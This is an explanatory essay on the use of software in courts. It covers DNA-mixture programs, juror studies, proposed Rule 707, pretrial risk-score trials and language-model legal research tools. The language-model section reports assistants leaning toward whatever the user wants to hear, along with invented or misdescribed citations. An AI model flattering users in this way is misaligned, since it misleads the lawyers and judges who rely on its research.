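Thompson wants developers to test their programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence in a case. Perlin and colleagues reply that eight peer-reviewed studies have already validated TrueAllele, on mixtures of DNA from two to ten people. In a conference presentation, Perlin, Legler and colleagues (2025) also rejected the argument that validation needs laboratory samples with known contributors. Thompson has the stronger position, because a program's own calculations can show that it is consistent, but only testing it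 on samples with known answers can show that it is right.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Perlin's company sells TrueAllele, and according to Cybergenetics (2023), the prosecutor had hired Thompson as an expert. The larger number helped the defendant, whereas the usual worry is that software will help the prosecution. No jury had to choose between the figures, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge after seeing the DNA evidence and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

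### How jurors respond to the numbers

A better program might not lead to better verdicts. In their review of risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well a tool performs on its own from what happens when a person uses its advice. The same distinction applies to jurors, who may misunderstand an accurate ratio or accept a wrong one.

Most of the best-known experiments with mock jurors concern statistics presented by human experts, so they are only indirect evidence of how people treat a program's conclusions. But they cast doubt on the idea that jurors are always overly impressed by numbers.

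David Kaye, Valerie Hans and colleagues ran one of the more realistic experiments, published in 2007 as *Statistics in the Jury Box*. They showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped robbery trial with disputed evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. The prosecution's expert said the test would exclude 99.98% of the population. Some jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but mistakes that favoured the defence were more common, and the figure did not overwhelm the jurors as a group.

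People can even adjust their beliefs in the wrong direction. Kristy Martire and colleagues reported in 2013 that when an expert described evidence as giving weak support to the prosecution, some participants became less likely to believe the defendant was guilty. A likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the odds a little, but "weak support" may sound like a polite way of saying the case has failed. Replacing the number with words, as the examiner did in *R v T*, can therefore create a new misunderstanding.

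Other experiments give more reason to worry. Jonathan Koehler, Audrey Chia and Samuel Lindsey (1995) told mock jurors both the tiny chance of a coincidental DNA match and the much larger chance of a laboratory error. The jurors responded much as if they had heard only the chance of coincidence. If that chance is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case out of 100, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is about 100, not a billion. This is because an innocent person is far more likely to be reported as a match through laboratory error than through coincidence.

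People can easily make the same mistake with DNA-mixture software. A ratio of 540 million accounts for uncertainty in the program's model, but not for the chance that someone switched two samples or entered the wrong account of the facts. When we include those chances, the evidence may still be very strong, but it can hardly be as strong as the program's figure indicates.

### Warnings, cross-examination and explanations

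Research on fingerprint evidence suggests that some warnings work better than others. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell (2013) varied how an examiner described a match. Stronger wording made little difference to the weight people gave the evidence, but they gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible.

When software weighs evidence, someone has to tell jurors what was uncertain. An analyst can explain that the number of contributors to a DNA sample was uncertain, and a lawyer can ask what the likelihood ratio would have been with four contributors instead of five. This questioning helps jurors decide whether the software made a mistake in this case, which a general reminder that computers make mistakes does not. But a good lawyer may also make them doubt a reliable result.

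Explanations may help jurors understand the evidence without changing what they decide. In the mitochondrial DNA experiment, the researchers also gave jurors notebooks and checklists, which seem to have improved their understanding somewhat. A checklist could also help with DNA mixtures, for example by reminding jurors to check whether the ratio concerns who left the DNA or how it got there.

A more direct experiment could use the California results. Researchers could show some mock jurors the ratio of 24, others the ratio of 1.2 million, and a third group both figures with an explanation of the threshold. If the third group gave the evidence about the same weight as the second, disclosing the disagreement would have done little good. The experiment should include deliberation, because a juror who understands the threshold might explain it to the others.

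### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert has to show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. The rule also covers experts who rely on software. It is less clear what happens when a party offers the software's output directly, or through a technician who ran the software but does not know how it works.

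The advisory committee that drafts federal evidence rules decided in November 2024 to work on this gap. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of the evidence involved. The committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting.

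Critics worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Civil liberties groups said that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. Other commentators saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait.

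The committee considered these comments on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance the proposal. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised version that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The opposing party would also receive reasonable notice. Under the draft guidance, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, which is close to what Thompson wants for DNA software.

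The committee did not release the revised version for public comment either, preferring to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

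Rule 707 would probably make little difference to most DNA-mixture cases, because an analyst normally testifies as an expert and Rule 702 already applies. It would matter more if courts began to admit the software's conclusions without expert testimony. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone could properly test such evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

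The draft guidance suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The advice is sensible, but such a general warning leaves jurors to guess how much it matters. In the California case, jurors would have learned more from hearing that another program, given fewer peaks, had produced a ratio of 24.

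## Risk scores and outcome predictions put before judges

A judge setting bail has to predict events such as whether the defendant will return for trial. Developers offer risk scores to help with these predictions, whereas DNA evidence helps a court decide what has already happened. The main question is whether judges who see a score make better decisions than judges who don't.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi break this into three questions:

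1. Does the tool predict what defendants will do?
2. Does it predict better than judges?
3. Do judges make better decisions when they have it?

They compare these to the stages of testing a new drug, which can be safe without working better than the existing treatment. Validation studies compare scores with what defendants later did, so they can't show what judges do with the scores. Supporters of risk scores still sometimes jump from the first question to the third. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a page about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), cites consistent validation studies as grounds for confidence that the tool, combined with professional judgment, "can contribute to improved pretrial decision making".

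### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts reoffending with the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of reoffenders the tool flags against the share of other people it flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would reach 1.

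A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For tools used at sentencing, the larger studies found values from 0.57 to 0.75. The tools clearly do better than chance, but they often rank two people in the wrong order.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants. It gives 100 of them a 50% chance of reoffending, 300 a 25% chance and 600 a 10% chance, and these probabilities are exactly right. Then 185 people will reoffend: 50 from the top group, 75 from the middle and 60 from the bottom. The AUC is about 0.69, which is typical of real pretrial tools. Almost a third of the reoffenders come from the lowest-risk group.

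Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for tax cases, because a program that predicted that nobody would reoffend would be correct for 815 of the 1,000 defendants. A judge also needs to know whether the probabilities are right, for example whether about a quarter of the people scored at 25% reoffend, but few validation studies report this.

Machine learning may not predict crime much better than older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence of an advantage, probably because the records contain only a few simple facts, such as age and past convictions.

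### Rearrest and the cut-off

The developer of a risk tool has to choose which outcome it predicts. Most tools predict rearrest or a new conviction, because police and courts record these, but neither is the same as committing a crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the number that do depends on where the police patrol. If two men sell the same amount of cannabis and police search people on one man's street twice as often, that man will look like the greater risk. Missed court dates are easier to measure, since the court records who turned up.

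Someone also has to decide where "high risk" begins. For the 1,000 defendants above, the choice looks like this:

| Cut-off | People flagged | Flagged but would not reoffend | Not flagged but would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 135 |
| 20% | 400 | 275 | 60 |

Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 20% flags 75 more people who would reoffend and 225 more who would not. That is three people wrongly flagged for each additional reoffender caught, so the lower cut-off makes sense only if missing a reoffender is at least three times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. That judgment might differ between a shoplifting charge and an armed robbery charge. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), the outcome a tool predicts and the way its developer measures accuracy are normative choices, as is the cut-off.

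With the PSA, the county makes much of this choice. The tool produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violence. A local "decision-making framework" then turns these into a recommendation that reflects the county's policies and resources. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same scores but opposite recommendations. A judge who sees only the recommendation may mistake local policy for a scientific finding.

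### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool later at issue in *State v. Loomis*, had wrongly labelled Black defendants in a Florida county as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also correct.

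Suppose a court uses one tool to predict reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 400 people have a 50% risk of reoffending and 600 have a 10% risk. In group B, 100 have a 50% risk and 900 have a 10% risk. The court flags everyone with a 50% risk. Half of the flagged people in each group reoffend, so the flag means the same thing for both. But in group A, the court flags 200 of the 740 people who do not reoffend, or 27%. In group B, it flags 50 of 860, or 6%.

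The court could reduce the gap by using a higher cut-off for group A, but then it would treat two people with the same risk differently. No imperfect tool can satisfy both measures except in unusual cases, such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate. Leaving race out of the data does not solve this, since other facts, such as age, are correlated with race. Leaving out sex can do harm, because the tool may then overestimate women's risk.

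The choice of measure again depends on values. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares most about the chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge wants the score to mean the same for everyone. If heavier policing explains part of group A's higher rate, even the claim that the flag means the same for both groups is doubtful.

### Comparing the software with judges

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published evidence that software can make better bail decisions than judges. They trained a machine-learning model on bail records and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The model could have cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

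Researchers running the simulation have to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. If a judge jails a woman before trial, nobody learns whether she would have come back to court. Researchers could assign her the average outcome of released defendants with the same record, but the judge may have jailed her for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. The model would then seem to do better than the judge by releasing her, but only because the data left out the threat.

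Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80% of defendants and a strict judge releases 60%. Both see the same mix of people, so the lenient judge's cases show how some of the defendants jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. The lenient judge still jails 20%, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how people like them would have behaved if released.

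The study also suggests that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of something minor and jailing safer people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants. This is hard to explain as a difference in values, because a judge who wants less crime should still start by jailing the people most likely to commit it.

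In a later study of the same data, Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but the benefits of replacing all their decisions depended on the policy one preferred. Rambachan's result is a better guide for courts because it does not assume that every judge has the same aims.

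But neither study tested the simpler tools that courts mostly use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the PSA with court officials in Dane County, Wisconsin. If the officials had always followed the PSA, they would have demanded cash bail from more people who would not have committed a new crime. The officials did better than the PSA if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which did better. The team also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide from the same facts, and it was harsher than the officials. Llama 3 is now old, and a newer model might do better.

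Laboratory comparisons do not settle whether risk tools predict reoffending better than judges do. In one well-known experiment, ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each guess whether they had been right. A judge may wait a year for that information or never get it. People did considerably worse in experiments that gave them no feedback.

### The Wisconsin trial

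Dane County also ran the first randomised field trial of a modern risk score. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court commissioners, who conduct first bail hearings there, received the PSA in a random half of cases. They could release a defendant on a "signature bond", which costs nothing, or demand cash bail.

Random assignment lets researchers compare the errors in the two halves of the cases without knowing what any particular person on cash bail would have done. Each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If commissioners with the score released ten more of these people than commissioners without it, they must also have demanded cash from ten fewer.

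The finding that errors did not differ significantly comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The figure of about 70% for how often judges followed the score does not show how much the score influenced them. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5% when they could, a difference of less than six percentage points.

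*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the trial's final report and covers the whole experiment. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, against 58% when the commissioner could not. Among all defendants, however, 28% of those whose commissioner could see the score were arrested for a new offence, compared with 27% of the others. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial disparities.

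Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the score may have predicted badly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, cash bail may have made little difference. They estimate that the commissioner's choice between a signature bond and cash bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

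If the second explanation is right, even a perfect prediction would have achieved little. A commissioner might know for certain that a man would miss his hearing and still have no useful way to prevent it. We would also learn more from the trial about bail than about the PSA.

A single case can't show whether a score was right. PBS Wisconsin followed a man facing several misdemeanour charges who had once failed to appear in court. The PSA recommended releasing him on a signature bond, and the commissioner, who thought it a "close call", agreed. Two months later the man came to court with his family and had no new offences, but he failed to appear for sentencing in October.

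### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges there were harsher than the tool. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score and 23.6% when they did. Their agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same change as in Wisconsin.

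The published figures imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the score were rearrested within two years, compared with about 17% in the group with it. Chance could easily explain that gap, but the figures are also consistent with an increase of around two percentage points. The score seems to have led judges to release more people, with an uncertain and probably small increase in crime. This result is more encouraging than Wisconsin's for anyone who thinks judges demand cash bail too often.

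Utah was also a favourable place to test a score. The judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up. They never saw the defendant or heard from a lawyer, so they had few of the personal details that might give a judge an advantage over a formula.

Imai and colleagues did not try to give a single verdict. They argue that a risk score answers the wrong question because it estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. They divide defendants into four groups:

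- people who would not be rearrested either way;
- people whom bail would keep from being rearrested;
- people who would be rearrested only if the judge demanded bail, perhaps because losing a job in jail made things worse;
- people who would be rearrested either way.

An ordinary risk score puts the second and fourth groups together, although bail helps with only one of them. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each group. They have not built one, and building one would be difficult because nobody sees the same defendant both released and on bail.

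They then compared decisions with and without the PSA under many different assumptions about how harmful each decision and outcome is. When they assumed that cash bail itself does more harm, the PSA improved decisions under a wider range of the other assumptions. Two judges could both read the Utah data correctly and disagree about whether the PSA helped, because one thinks a week in jail is a minor inconvenience and the other thinks it can ruin a life.

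### Judges who ignore or work around the scores

Outside these trials, judges have often declined to follow risk tools. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that New York City's tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool that the state had introduced in 2020.

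Even when judges respond to a risk score, the effect can fade. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk score overnight. The use of bonds that required no payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013, and The Intercept (2020) reports that the new tool had no effect on the number of people released or on racial disparities.

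A review that pooled 22 observational studies was more positive, finding small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because they compared a court before and after it adopted a tool. A court that adopts a risk score may also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways.

Judges in Virginia sometimes departed from the state's 2003 sentencing risk tool, which Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises their findings: people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the tool less over time. The gains in public safety that the tool's designers expected did not occur.

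The leniency towards young people was not necessarily a mistake. A 19-year-old burglar is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old one, so a risk tool gives him a higher score, but many judges think he is also less to blame. A bail judge in some places may consider only whether the defendant will return to court or reoffend. A sentencing judge also has to consider what the person deserves, so a score that leaves out blame can be a bad guide to the sentence even if it predicts reoffending well.

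Other departures are harder to defend. After controlling for other factors, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who departed from the advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Judges' discretion can therefore correct a score that doesn't account for youth, but it can also bring back a prejudice the score was meant to reduce.

These studies add to the evidence that judges do not simply follow risk scores. But in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) suggest that judges' freedom to ignore the tools has limited what the tools can achieve. Pressing judges to comply more often would help only if the recommendations were better than the judges' own decisions, and in Dane County they apparently were not.

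### When overriding helps

Many practitioners object to any statistical prediction of risk. One told The Intercept that such predictions are dehumanising and "rob people of their individual stories". The best argument for letting judges override a score is that some of those stories include relevant facts that the tool cannot take into account.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this by looking at cases in which judges overrode a bail algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers then collected more facts from the case files, such as whether a defendant was homeless or had an address in another state, and whether there were aggravating circumstances.

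The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A defendant from another state may seem likely to flee, and a judge who jails him may never learn that he would have returned to court.

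The sample included only 62 judges, so the details may not hold elsewhere. But the study suggests a more useful approach than asking all judges to follow the scores more often or less often. A court could tell individual judges which facts they tend to overrate, or ask them to record a reason whenever they override a score. If a judge kept giving "lives in another state" as the reason for bad decisions, the court could discuss that with the judge.

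Courts could also show scores more selectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that Dane County would have done best to show commissioners the PSA only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would have led to only about one fewer mistake in every 100 cases.

### Predicting what a judge will decide

Risk scores predict what a defendant will do, while outcome predictors, like the tax models that Alarie and Aidid describe, predict how a court will rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could reproduce most decisions by the judges it studied, although in some cases similar defendants received surprisingly different treatment. It is not obvious how judges should use predictions of their own decisions.

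Suppose a program has correctly predicted the outcomes of 80% of past employment cases, and it predicts that the worker in the present case will lose. The judge has read the file and thinks the worker should win. The judge cannot tell from the program's accuracy over many cases whether this is one of the 20% it gets wrong. The judge also cannot write that the worker loses because workers in similar cases usually lose, since that is not a legal reason.

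If courts aimed only to minimize mistakes over thousands of cases, a judge might do well to follow a sufficiently accurate program every time. That would require much better software and a different idea of a judge's role, because the law currently requires judges to do justice to the worker in front of them.

On this argument, only the program's explanation can help the judge with an individual case. If the explanation for a predicted loss is that the worker filed the claim a week late, the judge can check the date. The explanation might reveal something the judge had missed, and it would be useful even if the prediction was wrong because the court had extended the deadline. An explanation based on the claim's resemblance to 300 unsuccessful claims, or on the name of the worker's lawyer, would be much less useful.

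The argument seems right about why a judge should reach a decision, but it may go too far in dismissing bare predictions. A prediction could still alert a judge to a possible mistake. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of cases and a program in 80%, each case has only two possible outcomes, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the judge will be right in 18 of those and the program in eight. The judge should therefore usually stick to the original decision, but rereading those 26 files would give the judge a chance to catch eight of the ten mistakes.

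Real programs would probably catch fewer mistakes, because they learn from judges' decisions and may repeat the same mistakes. Judges would also have to spend time on 18 files they had already got right. A real program's 80% would usually measure agreement with earlier judges, so the alarm might only warn a judge who was about to depart from those judges' bad habits.

### A trial that could settle the question

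A better trial of risk scores would involve many judges in several places and randomise which judges receive scores, as well as randomising cases. A commissioner who sees scores in half of all hearings may also think differently about the other half, which would make the scores' effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to illustrate how such responses can distort a trial's results.

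In some cases, the judge should also record a provisional decision before seeing the score. Researchers could then see which decisions the score changed and whether those changes helped. Judges should do this in only some cases, because writing down a first decision might make them more reluctant to change it.

The trial would need about 7,500 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new arrests from 27% to 25%, and more if researchers randomised by judge. Even the Utah trial was too small for that. When the A2J Lab (2019), the Harvard group behind these experiments, launched trials in Iowa, it warned that credible results would take three to four years. But when the foundation that had paid for the PSA asked for an early report, the lab agreed to provide one based on the small fraction of cases with results.

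Before the trial starts, the court should state publicly how many unnecessary detentions it would accept to prevent one violent crime. Otherwise, as in Utah, people could agree on the results and still dispute whether the score had helped. The trial should also include a group of defendants who receive practical help getting to court, such as reminders and bus fare. Such help might do more good than a better prediction if bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20.

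Outcome predictors need a different test, since no later event shows whether a judgment was right. Researchers could give some judges only a prediction, others only the explanation, and a third group neither. Independent lawyers who did not know what each judge had received could then check the judgments for overlooked documents, missed deadlines and unanswered arguments.

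## Research and drafting with language models

A language model can produce a ten-page research memo, a summary of a case file or a draft judgment within minutes. That gives a lawyer or judge much more to check than a risk score does, and whoever signs the final version has to find the mistakes. The software is useful only if checking catches the serious ones and takes less time than the software saved.

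### How a legal research assistant works

A chatbot without access to a legal database answers from patterns it learned in training. A legal research assistant looks for sources first and then writes from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a salon can stop a hairdresser from working for a rival for two years. The assistant works in four steps:

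1. It turns the question into one or more searches of a database of cases and statutes.
2. It picks the passages that seem closest to the question, perhaps ten out of millions.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The language model writes an answer and attaches a source to each claim.

The search limits what the model can use. If the leading case uses the term "restraint of trade" and the software searches for "non-compete", that case may never reach the prompt. Even when it has the right passages, the model writes by choosing probable words, so a sentence can differ from the source cited for it.

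### Errors that a citation check misses

| Error | Example | Does looking up the citation catch it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented case | The memo cites a decision that no court made | Usually | A search in a second database |
| A real case misdescribed | The memo cites a case for enforcing the clause, but the court struck the clause down | No | Reading the case |
| A missed authority | The memo relies on a decision that a higher court later overturned | No | A citator or a separate search |
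| One-sided framing | The memo includes only the cases that salons won | No | An opponent, or a lawyer who knows the field |

Hicks (2026) gives a similar list in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit whose free lookup tool checks citations against more than 18 million in its database. The tool shows whether a case exists and where to read it, but not whether it supports the argument. A citator goes further by tracking whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. But it starts from a case the lawyer already has, so it may not lead to an important case that the search missed.

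The check also has to be independent of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Misdescribed cases are harder to catch because the citation looks fine. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the source has the authority to support the particular claim. A dissenting opinion, for example, is a real source but does not establish what the court decided.

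A superficial correction can make the errors in an AI-assisted brief harder to detect. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so readers had one less thing to check against the original.

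The wording of a user's question can make a language model's answer one-sided. A lawyer who asks for cases showing that a non-compete clause is enforceable will probably get them, and each may be real and accurately described. Such a list can be useful to an advocate who knows the other side's cases, but it is dangerous for a judge, or for an advocate who mistakes it for a fair picture of the law.

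In the best-known test of these products, now dated, a Stanford team in 2024 tested commercial research assistants, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) reported errors in 17% to 33% of answers. These errors included citing a real source for a claim it did not support, so the figures are not a rate of invented cases. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* lists the causes the team found: poor searches, sources that did not apply to the question, faulty reasoning and a tendency to agree with the user. Better models should make fewer reasoning errors, but even a very good model can still fail when a source is missing.

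### What happened when law students used AI

The best experiments on people working with these tools used law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial, using GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, first released in 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found larger gains with newer tools. They gave 127 students six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering) and two with Vincent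 AI (a research assistant that retrieves legal sources). Graders did not know which tool a student had used.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results from the working paper:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, on the tasks that improved | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Less time, on five of the six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
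| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Students without AI produced about as many hallucinations as those using Vincent. If everyone finished, students completed about 254 assignments with each tool, so o1-preview's 11 hallucinations affected at most one assignment in 23. The students missed these errors in whatever checking they did. A busy law firm might accept that rate in internal notes but would be unlikely to accept it in court filings.

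The quality gains came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview improved it when students had to analyse a single document they had been given. This makes checking harder, because a supervisor knows to look more closely at a muddled memo from a trainee, but AI can write a wrong memo as clearly as a correct one.

The trial does not show how much time would still be saved after a thorough check. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours: one to find ten cases, two and a half to read them, and one and a half to write. If AI does the searching and writing in a few minutes, a lawyer who still reads all ten cases saves nearly half the time. A careful lawyer would have read the cases without AI too, so the reading adds no time. But lawyers would be strongly tempted to skip it, because that would roughly double the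 saving.

### Better notes and worse revisions

A later trial at the University of Minnesota examined whether early use of AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. About 100 students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four stages. Students first had 75 minutes to turn five sources into a memo on the legal rule, and half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then answered six questions without notes or AI, and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini.

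Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%. Students who had used AI also did better on the second task, the client's problem, which everyone completed without it. The law school suggests that early access strengthened their independent reasoning. But students could consult their first memo during the second task, so the AI group may simply have had better notes. That would still be a real benefit, but it would be little evidence of stronger reasoning.

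The results of the final stage were less encouraging. Students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, but some with strong drafts made them worse. Part of this pattern could be chance, because a very high score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. The best drafts would therefore tend to score a little lower on a second grading even if they had barely changed. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline was due to chance. It is still worth the small effort for a lawyer with a good draft to compare the AI's version with it line by line before accepting the changes.

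The participants were students with fixed sources and short deadlines. Experienced lawyers would probably spot more errors, but they would also gain less from help with an area of law they already knew.

### How well current models do legal work

The models in these trials are now old. Newer ones do much better but still make enough mistakes to need checking. *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company Vals AI updated on 19 November 2026, uses 120 unpublished tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. In each task, a model receives a set of files and must produce finished legal work. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 27.1% of the tasks.

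Both numbers can be true because each task has many requirements. If a task had 35 requirements and the model met each one 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 35 only about 27% of the time. The lower figure is a better guide for a supervising lawyer to how often a document needs correcting, and the higher one is a better guide to how much correcting it needs. Neither figure measures how serious an omission is, which could be anything from a formatting detail to a clause that protects the client.

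The test has other limits. Two language models grade the work, and the models being tested cannot use the internet, so it mostly tests how well they work from supplied documents rather than whether they can find case law. It also does not compare the models with lawyers, and many junior lawyers' first drafts would probably fail such a strict standard. At about $10 and half an hour per task, Gemini 4 Argon could be useful well before it is perfect. Harvey wants lawyers to delegate work to AI and then review it, which suits these results as long as the lawyers actually review it.

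In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions about American law. One product, Alexi, scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to Alexi's own press release on Business Wire. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that the lawyers averaged 25 minutes per question, while the products took less than five.

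Most firms would have lawyers use the products, but Vals did not test that combination. Suppose a tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, at five minutes each, and a lawyer then spends ten minutes checking each answer and corrects half of the mistakes. The result is 90 correct answers at 15 minutes each, compared with 71 at 25 minutes. If the lawyer catches none of the mistakes, the ten minutes are wasted. The benefit of checking therefore depends on the share of mistakes lawyers catch, which Vals did not measure.

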